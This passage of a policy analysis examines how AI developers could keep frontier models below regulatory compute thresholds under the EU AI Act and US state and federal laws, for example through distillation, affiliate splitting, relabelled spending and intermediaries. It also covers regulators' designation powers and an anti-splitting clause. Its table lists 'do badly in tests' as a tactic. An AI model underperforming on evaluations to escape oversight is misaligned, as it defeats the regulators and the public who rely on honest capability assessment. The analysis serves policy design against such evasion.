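The main objection is that people need to know the law before they act. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* acknowledges that taxpayers may generally rely on detailed rules when planning, even though courts sometimes deny the benefits of a transaction that satisfies those rules. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* argues that many perfectly innocent decisions are partly tax-motivated. In August 2026, nine of the twelve participating Tenth Circuit judges declined to support a rehearing of *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States*. Judge Allison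 Eid dissented, writing that the broad test left too much to courts and the government.

The objection is especially strong for compute thresholds, whose main advantage is certainty. A doctrine limited to arrangements with no serious purpose besides avoidance would preserve most of that certainty. A regulator could also offer advance rulings, as many tax authorities do.

Another difficulty is that tax courts often decide cases years after the event, as in *Liberty Global*, which concerned transactions from 2018. The delay does limited harm in tax, because the taxpayer can still pay what it owes with interest. A developer that loses a similar case over an AI rule can still evaluate its model, but the public may already have used it for years.

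## Powers to designate models, update thresholds and disregard artificial arrangements

A regulator can respond to arbitrage faster than a court if the law already gives it the power to do so. It might designate a model that falls below a threshold, change the threshold, or disregard an arrangement made to stay under it. The European Commission has the first two powers, but California's regulators have neither because the legislature kept control of the definitions.

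### How the EU designates a model

Under the AI Act's classification rule as of July 27, 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have high impact capabilities. Under the procedures in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider bears the burden of rebutting that presumption, while the Commission bears the burden of showing equivalence.

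When a provider notifies the Commission that its model is above the threshold, it can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, it can also submit evidence that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The model stays in the upper tier unless the provider persuades the Commission.

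Below the threshold, the Commission has to make the case:

1. It starts on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The alert must concern a concrete risk at EU level.
2. It gathers evidence. It can demand information from the provider, and a refusal is itself punishable by a fine, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.
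3. It assesses the model against the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.
4. It hears the provider. Article 52 doesn't mention a hearing here, but general EU law requires one before a decision that harms a particular company.
5. If it designates the model, the provider takes on the upper tier's duties, and the Commission adds the model to a public list.
6. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only for objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission may refuse. The provider can also challenge the designation in the EU's General Court.

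Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists criteria covering a model's size, data, compute, inputs and outputs, capabilities, and users. A developer could make its model look smaller on several of these criteria without making it much weaker.

| Criterion | How a developer could look smaller |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Train a smaller model for longer, or distil a larger one |
| Quality or size of the training data | Use less data of higher quality, although quality counts too |
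| Training compute | Use any of the methods in the earlier sections |
| Types of input and output | Remove a feature, which is a real change |
| Capabilities, autonomy and access to tools | Do badly in tests |
| Registered business users (high impact presumed from 10,000 in the EU) | Sell through an intermediary that registers the customers itself |
| Registered end users | Use an intermediary, or don't require registration |

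None of this guarantees that a model escapes designation, because the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of the criteria. A model with modest compute and few registered users could still qualify on capabilities alone. The European Commission writes in its FAQ on the Act that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Designation is therefore the EU's best answer to a developer that moves compute from training to deployment, because the criteria, unlike the threshold, cover what the model can do with tools.

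### Why the power may be slow to use

The FAQ, as it stood in April 2026, explained designation without naming a designated model. The Commission does not appear to have confirmed any designation below 10^25 FLOP since then. It also seems in no hurry to develop the criteria, which an internal document listed among the rules it had "de-prioritized" for the year, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission can still designate a model because the Annex XIII criteria already apply, but developers have little guidance beyond an unweighted list of factors.

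The AI Office also has little enforcement experience. It sent its first formal requests for information only on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, gives some idea of how long a designation could take. The Act presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it meets certain size thresholds, and also lets the Commission designate companies that don't. In September 2023 the Commission began investigating iPadOS, the operating system of Apple's tablets, which had too few users to meet the thresholds. It designated iPadOS in April 2024, almost eight months later.

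If an AI developer releases a model in January that was trained with 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the Commission designates it in September, the upper tier's duties start in September. A provider that wrongly failed to notify would have had those duties from the moment its model met the condition. If the developer replaces the model the following January with another trained from scratch, also just under the threshold, the Commission has to start again. The Commission had far more time with iPadOS, which Apple updates but doesn't replace every year.

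### MetLife and GE Capital

American financial regulators have more experience with designation. The Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary. The council can place a nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if its distress could threaten the financial system. It designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife, but none of them still had the status by October 2018.

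MetLife, a large insurer, sued soon after its designation in December 2014. In March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, struck the designation down. The council's own guidance had committed it to assessing how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed the distress and considered only the consequences. Collyer also held that the council should have weighed the cost of designation to MetLife. The government appealed, then dropped the case in 2018 under a new administration.

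The Commission would face different courts and a different statute, but similar arguments could succeed. EU courts generally hold the Commission to its published guidance unless it gives good reasons for departing from it. Publishing detailed criteria would therefore give developers more certainty but also more grounds to sue. The judgment also shows how hard it is to prove a risk that hasn't materialised, which is mainly what the Commission would have to prove about a model below the threshold.

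GE Capital, the financial arm of General Electric, got its designation removed by shrinking. The council designated it in July 2013. In April 2015 GE announced that it would sell most of the business, and by June 2016, when the council removed the designation, GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half and relied far less on short-term borrowing. The company had become less dangerous to the financial system, so this wasn't arbitrage. But some of the lending moved to companies outside bank regulation. For example, GE sold Antares, which lends to firms owned by private equity funds, to a Canadian pension fund.

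A designated AI developer has no equivalent way to shrink a model it has already trained. It could withdraw the model from the EU, replace it or restrict its access to tools. Restricting the tools might justify a reassessment, but the Commission would want to know whether customers could add them back.

### Who can change the numbers

Designation deals with one model at a time. If many capable models fall below a threshold, the regulator would do better to change the threshold.

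| Law | Who can change the threshold | Direction | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, by delegated act | Up or down | Parliament or the Council can object within three months, which either can extend by another three |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology | Up or down | Needs a new statute |
| New York RAISE Act | The legislature, unless it has authorised the state's new AI office to do so | Up or down | Normally needs a new statute |
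| US FRONTIER Act (bill) | An under secretary in the Commerce Department, by regulation | Up only | Review at least every two years; 180 days' notice |

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act. This is a rule that the Commission adopts under a power in an existing law, so it doesn't need a new vote on the AI Act. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art, although the Commission decides when that is.

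New York's amended act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier developers. The office can gather information that California's Department of Technology won't have, such as large developers' disclosure statements. But an agency normally can't change a number in a statute by regulation, so the office's information would mainly help legislators write the next bill.

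The U.S. House of Representatives' bill requires the under secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking into account factors such as advances in algorithms and hardware. But the under secretary may only increase the thresholds. If developers learned to build dangerous models with 5 × 10^25 operations, the under secretary could not lower the 10^26 threshold to cover them. The bill's sponsors presumably wanted to protect small companies from an expanding law, but the restriction means that only Congress could address arbitrage below the threshold.

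### The debate over 10^25

Far more models exceed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP now than when legislators chose it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that about 30 publicly available models were above it in April 2025 and two were above 10^26 FLOP. To forecast the numbers to the end of 2028, they projected the total computing power used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go into training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the same pattern as in 2017 to 2023.

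| Threshold | Median forecast | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model so far, each year | 14 to 16 | 6 to 35 |

The forecast is rough because it relies on a database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones. It also leaves out models that companies build by modifying others, and includes models that nobody will offer in the EU. Even the low end would strain the present system. The people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the upper tier's duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website of the Future of Life Institute. One provider can have many models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the threshold clearly covers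 more than the handful of companies the drafters had in mind.

Technical progress can justify moving the threshold in either direction. As the most advanced models improve, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP falls further behind them, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But algorithms improve too. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, cites research in which better algorithms were worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP would take only

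10^25 ÷ 2^(36/9) ≈ 6 × 10^23

three years later. If a certain ability is dangerous however common it becomes, this is a reason to lower the threshold. The Act's wording favours the comparison with the most advanced models, while the public's exposure to a biological or cyber attack depends more on what a model can do in absolute terms.

Political pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising the threshold, together with a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52 already has such a mechanism, but only for exceptional cases. Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

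The Commission has so far kept the compute threshold at 10^25. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, but Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that in April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. The summer's amendments to the Act left the threshold unchanged, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act changing it since.

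### What a higher threshold would allow

On the median forecasts, raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove about 84 of 165 models from the presumption by 2028. The AI Office could then concentrate on the rest, but developers could also use ten times as much compute while staying below the threshold.

If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, Cursor's Composer 2.5, at an estimated 2 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, would drop out of the upper tier without any change to the model. The effect on distillation could be larger. Under the present limit, the unreleased teacher in the earlier example can generate only about 2.75 trillion tokens for its student. Under the higher limit, it could generate almost 48 trillion, or supply its probabilities for all of the student's training data, so the counting rule would hardly restrict the developer.

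A higher threshold therefore makes sense only if the Commission is willing to designate capable models below it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats the threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, not as the final test. The Commission could require a short notification at 10^25 and the full duties at 10^26 or after designation. Developers would still have a reason to stay below 10^26, but the Commission would know which models to look at. Creating a duty to notify without the other duties would probably require amending the Act.

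### A threshold relative to the largest model

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves automatically, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. The number of models it covers stays at a median of 14 to 16 a year because the threshold rises with the frontier.

If the threshold is set at a tenth of the largest model's training compute, a developer can't rely on a number known years in advance to stay just below it. But it could benefit from another company's large training run. Suppose the largest model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If one company then trains a model with 2 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26, and a competitor's model at 10^26 drops out of the upper tier the same day. A company with a huge model and several smaller ones could move the smaller ones out of the upper tier in this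 way. Training the huge model for that purpose alone would be far too expensive, but a company that planned to train it anyway might time its announcement to suit its other releases.

A developer also couldn't check its own status without knowing how much compute other companies used for their models, which they rarely publish. A regulator could solve both problems by announcing a fixed figure once a year and keeping every released model in the tier it was in on its release date. Developers would then have a known number to stay under again, but only for a year at a time.

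A relative threshold always exempts all but the largest models, even if models a tenth their size have become capable of serious harm. This is a larger weakness than its exposure to gaming.

### Combining compute with other measures

The Commission could instead also place a model in the upper tier if it does well enough on certain tests or reaches enough users, even if it falls below the compute threshold. Some of the groundwork exists in the six studies that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre released in October 2025, which include one on identifying high-impact capabilities and one on a model's reach, as well as the study by Erben and colleagues.

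Each new measure brings its own kind of arbitrage. A developer could train a model to refuse the questions in a published test, or submit the model for testing without the tools its customers use. It could also sell through a cloud company to reduce its count of registered users. The reason for having several measures is that a developer would struggle to do all of these at once and keep its product attractive. A regulator could make arbitrage harder still by keeping some test questions secret and testing the model with the tools that customers get.

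*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), explains that capability tests can also discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, if finding one brings a model under the law. That would be especially harmful now, because the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about these abilities. The regulator could avoid this by running the tests itself or by requiring every developer above a lower compute threshold to run them.

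### Regulating companies by research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the threshold to the company rather than the model. Under their sample wording, a developer is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The law could then address the company's activities as a whole, including how it protects secret algorithms and guards against sabotage by its staff.

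They argue that states may give different answers to the disputed questions about how to count compute, and that developers have an incentive to exploit those answers. The list of companies spending over $1 billion changes more slowly than the methods those companies use.

A spending trigger would defeat most of the techniques in the earlier sections, because a company that distils its models, splits them into specialist models or shifts work to inference still pays for the research. It would also cover the laboratory in an earlier example that spent $1.5 billion a year but earned only $10 million, even though that laboratory falls outside California's upper tier and the FRONTIER bill.

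But a company could rearrange its spending:

- **Dividing it between affiliates.** The sample wording covers "an individual or entity" and doesn't add affiliates together. A group could have two subsidiaries spend $700 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan do mention covering closely related groups, so a final version could easily fix this.
- **Relabelling it.** A company could record engineers' salaries as product development or customer support. The FRONTIER bill counts spending regardless of how a company treats it for accounting or tax, but someone still has to decide what each engineer was working on.
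- **Buying the result.** A company could pay another firm for a trained base model and argue that the price was a purchase, not research.
- **Moving it to another year.** A company that needs $1.8 billion for a project could try to spend $900 million in each of two years.

The last of these would delay the company, which matters a great deal in this industry. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test of planned spending doesn't prevent this arrangement, because neither year's spending exceeds the limit. A test over 36 months, like the one in the FRONTIER bill, would make it harder.

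A spending trigger also misses companies that achieve a lot with little money. That isn't arbitrage, but it matters more as training gets cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators would have to adjust the figure from time to time, and suggest that a law could cover companies that meet either of two spending tests.

### The Digital Markets Act's clause against splitting

Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act deals with companies that arrange themselves to stay below a threshold. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or €75 billion in market value, and its platform also has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A company might try to avoid this presumption by dividing one service into three with 20 million users each.

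Article 13 says that a company may not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to circumvent those thresholds, by contractual, technical or any other means. The Commission can still designate a company that does this, and it can demand information if it suspects a company of doing so.

Companies have argued that one product is really several. Apple told the Commission that Safari was three separate browsers, for its phones, tablets and computers, and that only the phone version met the thresholds. The Commission rejected this because Safari serves the same purpose on every device. It interpreted "service" by looking at what users do with the product, and did not need Article 13. A court could interpret "model" in the AI Act in much the same way.

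The EU AI Act and the American state laws on frontier models don't appear to have a similar clause for their thresholds, and the definitions and rulemaking provisions of the FRONTIER bill don't contain one. The existing laws have only narrower protections. SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue, and the AI Act covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, a rule intended, according to its recitals, to prevent circumvention. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have told courts to disregard corporate structures built to avoid liability, but that clause dealt with who was liable for a violation, not whether the law applied.

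### What an AI clause would need to say

An AI version of Article 13 would have to compare models' capabilities as well as their total compute. If a platform with 60 million users splits into three, the parts still have about 60 million users between them, so the Commission can add them up. Adding up the compute of three small AI models is less informative, because together they may be much less capable than one model with the same total.

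It would also need to leave ordinary engineering alone. A clause might read:

> If a person divides the training, ownership or supply of a model, and a main purpose of the division is to keep a model or company below a threshold in this Act, the regulator may treat the parts as one, but only if together they provide substantially the same capabilities as a model above the threshold. This section does not apply to a training method that a developer could reasonably have chosen if the threshold did not exist.

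The purpose test comes from tax law, where "a main purpose" is easier for the authority to prove than the EU courts' "essential aim". The comparison of capabilities protects a developer whose divided product is weaker, and the last sentence protects research into cheaper training.

| Arrangement | Likely result under the clause |
|---|---|
| Two affiliates each do half of one training run, with no other reason for the split | The regulator adds their compute together |
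| A router joins three separately trained models | Depends on test results and on evidence of purpose |
| An independent distributor sells the model, so the developer's revenue stays under $500 million | Hard to reach if the distributor bears real commercial risk |
| A smaller model reasons for longer before answering | Not covered, since this is a training and design choice |
| A student model learns from an unreleased teacher | Not covered in most cases |

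Like the tax doctrines, the clause works better on corporate arrangements than on technical ones. For distillation, a specific rule, such as the one New York dropped, would give developers clearer notice and wouldn't require anyone to prove a motive.

The clause would also need to set the date from which the duties apply. If they apply only from the regulator's decision, a developer loses nothing by trying to avoid them. If they apply from the model's release, a developer may have broken rules it honestly thought did not cover it. A reasonable compromise would be to apply the duties from release only to developers that had not disclosed the arrangement in advance. The clause should also let a developer ask for a binding ruling before it starts training. Because training runs last months, the ruling would have to come within weeks to be useful.

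Purpose would be hard to prove even with a good clause. The best evidence is usually internal messages, and a well-advised company would soon write about cost savings instead of thresholds. The regulator might have more success with the timing of decisions, such as stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP when the company had reserved chips for another two weeks.

### The costs of discretion

All these powers make the law less predictable, and predictability was the main reason for using a compute threshold. A developer at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP can't be sure it will stay outside the upper tier. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of models it would and wouldn't designate, but as MetLife's case shows, a regulator that publishes its reasoning can later lose in court for departing from it.

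Discretion also takes time and staff, whereas a numerical threshold triggers duties without anyone having to make a decision. Under the procedural rules on EUR-Lex, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with a provider and let it respond before imposing a fine. These safeguards are right, but they slow down an office that is already short of staff.

Companies and governments can try to influence any decision that officials can make. The French and German campaign to raise the EU threshold openly aimed to help local companies. Pressure can also lead officials not to act, which is harder to see. Uuk summarises a New York Times report that the Commission's leaders had yet to decide whether to regulate AI more strictly, partly because of the economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries don't do the same. The licence letters for AI chips show the same risk, since the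 US government reversed its position on the H20 within three months.

These burdens fall more heavily on smaller developers. A large developer can afford lawyers who know how the AI Office makes decisions, and can go to court if the Office decides against it. A smaller one may stay well below the threshold or out of the EU. This is a reason to reserve designation for the few models that are clearly as capable as those above the threshold, and to deal with common techniques through the counting rules.

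A legislature could go further and drop the thresholds, requiring every developer to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm. A developer would then gain nothing from a lower compute count, but it would have new reasons to do as little as possible to meet the duty. It could choose a lenient auditor, run tests its model was likely to pass or define unacceptable risk so narrowly that nothing qualified. Part of this problem already exists above the EU threshold, because the Act leaves much of the detail to other documents. The European Parliament's research service notes that by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models and was pointing providers to the Code of Practice instead. A broad duty would therefore shift much of the gaming from who is covered to what counts as enough care. That would still be some improvement, because the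 developer would have to do at least some safety work and explain it to a regulator, while a developer that stays below a threshold may have to do neither.

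## Whether arbitrage around AI thresholds is a serious practical risk

Most of the techniques described so far are lawful and work at least partly, but a developer has to give something up to use them. A leading laboratory would usually lose far more than it gained by avoiding the duties. A smaller developer just above a threshold has more reason to use them. Some laboratories have also cut training compute for commercial reasons, which can leave powerful models below a threshold even if nobody meant to avoid it.

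### The developer's calculation

Arbitrage pays when

S > R + L + p × D

S is the compliance cost the developer saves, R is the cost of restructuring, and L is the value of the lost ability, minus any compute saved. The last term is the expected cost of being caught, where p is the chance that the regulator designates the model anyway and D is the cost of designation, including bad publicity.

Training costs are the best-documented part of this question. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that training a model at 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars and that, as of 2025, training the most advanced models costs hundreds of millions. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training xAI's Grok 4 at around $500 million.

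Compliance costs are much harder to estimate. The table uses an assumed $5 million for both companies, and the sales figures are also assumptions. Compute costs are based on the same chip prices as before.

| | Leading laboratory | Smaller developer |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training run | 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, $500 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, $17 million |
| Threshold | 10^26 (California) | 10^25 (EU) |
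| Compliance cost saved | $5 million | $5 million |
| Compute saved | $360 million | $3 million |
| Sales lost | $500 million (10% of $5 billion) | $3 million (3% of $100 million) |
| Engineering and a year's extra inference | Not counted | $1.7 million |
| Expected cost of designation | None, since California has no such power | $0.6 million |
| **Result** | **Loss of $135 million** | **Gain of $2.7 million** |

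To stay below the threshold, the laboratory would have to give up 72 percent of its planned compute, which would make sense only if compliance cost more than $140 million. Staying below it would probably save less than $5 million, because the laboratory would still need a safety framework if it had even one other model above the threshold.

The smaller developer gives up only 18 percent of its compute and makes up the difference by having the model reason for longer. It loses a few customers who dislike slower answers. Without the threshold, this plan would lose $1.7 million, so the developer would train the larger model. This is arbitrage because the threshold changes the developer's decision. Compliance costs equal about 30 percent of the smaller developer's training budget and 1 percent of the laboratory's.

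The plan saves money only if compliance costs more than about $2 million. That figure rests on the table's assumption of a 10 percent chance that the developer is designated, in which case it takes on the duties anyway and pays another $1 million in legal costs. If the chance were 50 percent, compliance would have to cost more than $4.4 million. A developer that is designated isn't fined, so it ends up only slightly worse off than if it had complied from the start. A developer that miscounts and is really above the threshold risks a larger loss, since the maximum fine is at least €15 million, about as much as it spent on training.

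The result depends on both the developer's size and its distance from the threshold. A laboratory planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations would need to cut its compute by only about 5 percent, so its calculation would be much closer to the smaller developer's.

### Reasons to think the risk is small

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published shortly after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, defends thresholds as a first filter. A regulator uses compute to decide which models to test, and restricts a model only if the tests find something dangerous. If the threshold rises over time, only a handful of companies have to comply, and they can afford to. The article's main argument for the filter is that the most capable language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so a company that stayed under the threshold would fall behind its competitors.

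That argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. In September 2025, Epoch AI noted that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute. Some models that used far more, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better than their rivals. The article anticipated part of this problem when it discussed o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and suggested counting reinforcement learning or inference, or covering any model as capable as those above the threshold.

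The present duties are light, which is a stronger reason to doubt that companies will go to much trouble to avoid them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the three requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. A company that writes its own safety rules has less reason to avoid them, though it can be held to them.

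Many laboratories also do some of the required work voluntarily. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation of how its safety, security and transparency work fits the EU's Code of Practice. A company that would test its models anyway avoids only the paperwork and legal exposure by getting below a threshold.

Some laboratories are discussing voluntary limits, which can have the same kind of gap as legal ones. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published the loss curve of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities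 for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a developer could make a model much more capable at that stage without getting any closer to the limit.

### Reasons to think the risk is large

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies by research spending, argued the opposite in 2024. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* compares compute thresholds with the size thresholds in banking law. Banks generally want to grow, so staying under a size threshold conflicts with their goals, whereas AI developers already want to reduce their compute costs and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Since banks clustered below $10 billion even though they wanted to grow, AI developers should be at least as ready to stay below a compute threshold.

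Ball gives several examples of how fast efficiency was improving. Cohere, a company that makes language models for businesses, had released one that beat the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth of the parameters. Sakana AI, a Japanese research company, had merged existing open models into a better one with very little new training. (The EU's rule on reused weights would now count the compute behind the merged models.)

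The argument shows that models will drift below a fixed threshold, but it is less clear that the threshold will be the reason. The laboratory in the table would save $360 million in compute and $5 million in compliance costs, so it would choose the smaller run whatever the law said, provided it could make that run equally good. The smaller developer would save $3 million in compute and $5 million in compliance costs. Arbitrage is therefore most likely among companies with cheap training runs.

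A policy paper from Cohere's research arm, Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), names "gamification" as one of the likely consequences of compute thresholds. It gives two examples:

- A developer could hold down its training compute and improve the model by other means.
- A developer could limit the share of biological data in its training set. President Biden's executive order had a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general one, for models trained mainly on such data.

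Cohere presented both as possibilities and didn't identify anyone who had done either. The second would now achieve nothing in the United States, since the order no longer applies.

Rules that count compute separately for each customer or data center are easier to get around. Ball's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional, discusses proposals to make data centers check the identity of customers who buy enough compute to train a very large model. A customer could split one run among three or four data centers and stay below the limit at each. Ball didn't expect leading American companies to do this and worried more about other actors. Training across distant sites is also technically difficult. Splitting a run doesn't affect the EU or state thresholds, which count the total wherever the training happens, but it would weaken the cloud records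 a regulator might use to check that total.

Heavier duties would make arbitrage more attractive. In October 2026, the technology investor David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, criticised a federal bill drafted by Anthropic. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, a threshold that Sacks argued would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. In November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he also warned that the costs would favour richer laboratories over smaller ones.

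If the United States adopted the EU's threshold, the smaller developer in the table could avoid duties in both markets with the same 18 percent cut. A size test like California's would protect that developer from the sudden increase in duties, but a growing company would then have a reason to stay below the size limit instead.

### What the model counts show

If developers were deliberately staying under 10^25 FLOP, their models might cluster just below it, but the available data aren't precise enough to tell whether they do. Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above the threshold and another 22 that are probably, but not certainly, below it. The list appears to date from mid-2025, before the EU's duties began, so it can serve as a baseline for later comparison but is of little use for judging how developers responded to those duties.

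Six of the 33 models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, just above the threshold. They include Mistral Large, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and Inflection-2. Epoch AI also mentions models that fell slightly below it, such as Meta's video generator Movie Gen. Developers had evidently been training models just above and just below the threshold when they had no duties to avoid. Any future cluster near the threshold would have to be compared with that pattern.

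Most of the estimates are also too rough to show bunching below a threshold. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 as high-precision. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often infers training compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in its own checks. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. An average error could make a model trained with 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP appear anywhere from about 4.4 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25. The bunching in Nvidia's export chips was easy to see because Nvidia published their specifications.

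The numbers above 10^26 are even less certain. In the same list, Epoch AI gives figures above that level for only two models, Grok-3 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed it by the start of 2027, or about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The projection covers only announced models and counts a model and its later versions as one, as with DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

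No developer appears to have said publicly that a compute threshold shaped one of its models. This is only weak evidence that thresholds have had no effect, because a developer would gain nothing by announcing that it had responded to one and might attract a designation. The European Commission could get better evidence by using its power to demand information. For each model trained with, say, between 7 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, it could ask for the training plan as well as the final compute total. Evidence that a developer cut its planned compute shortly after receiving legal advice would be much more informative than estimates of how much compute each model used.

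### GPT-5 and the models below 10^26

The best-known fall in training compute has a convincing commercial explanation. Each earlier version of GPT used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5.

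Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for everything that followed. New methods of teaching models to reason then made the later stage far more productive. Epoch AI illustrates the change with approximate costs:

| | Pre-training | Later training |
|---|---|---|
| Older approach | $200 million | $2 million |
| With the new reasoning methods, for the same performance | $20 million | $2 million |

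This explains how OpenAI could use less compute but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was short of time. Reasoning methods need a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI was probably alarmed to find GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic.

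Epoch AI doesn't mention regulation as a motive, and it was an unlikely one in the United States because GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after Trump had revoked the executive order and before California had enacted SB 53. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which was already below 10^26.

The case still matters for regulators because OpenAI's total research didn't shrink. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. More of the work went into experiments, which the EU's counting rule leaves out, and less into the final training run. If the threshold were based on research spending, the figure compared against it would have risen.

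Anthropic has since made a similar disclosure. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them considerably less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These included models that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Days earlier, Sacks had put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP.

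McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress, so this looks like drift rather than arbitrage. Since June, Anthropic has also proposed a stricter rule that would lower the threshold to 10^25 for large developers, and McCandlish acknowledged that this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. A company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to propose that, although Sacks would reply that a rich laboratory can bear costs its smaller rivals can't.

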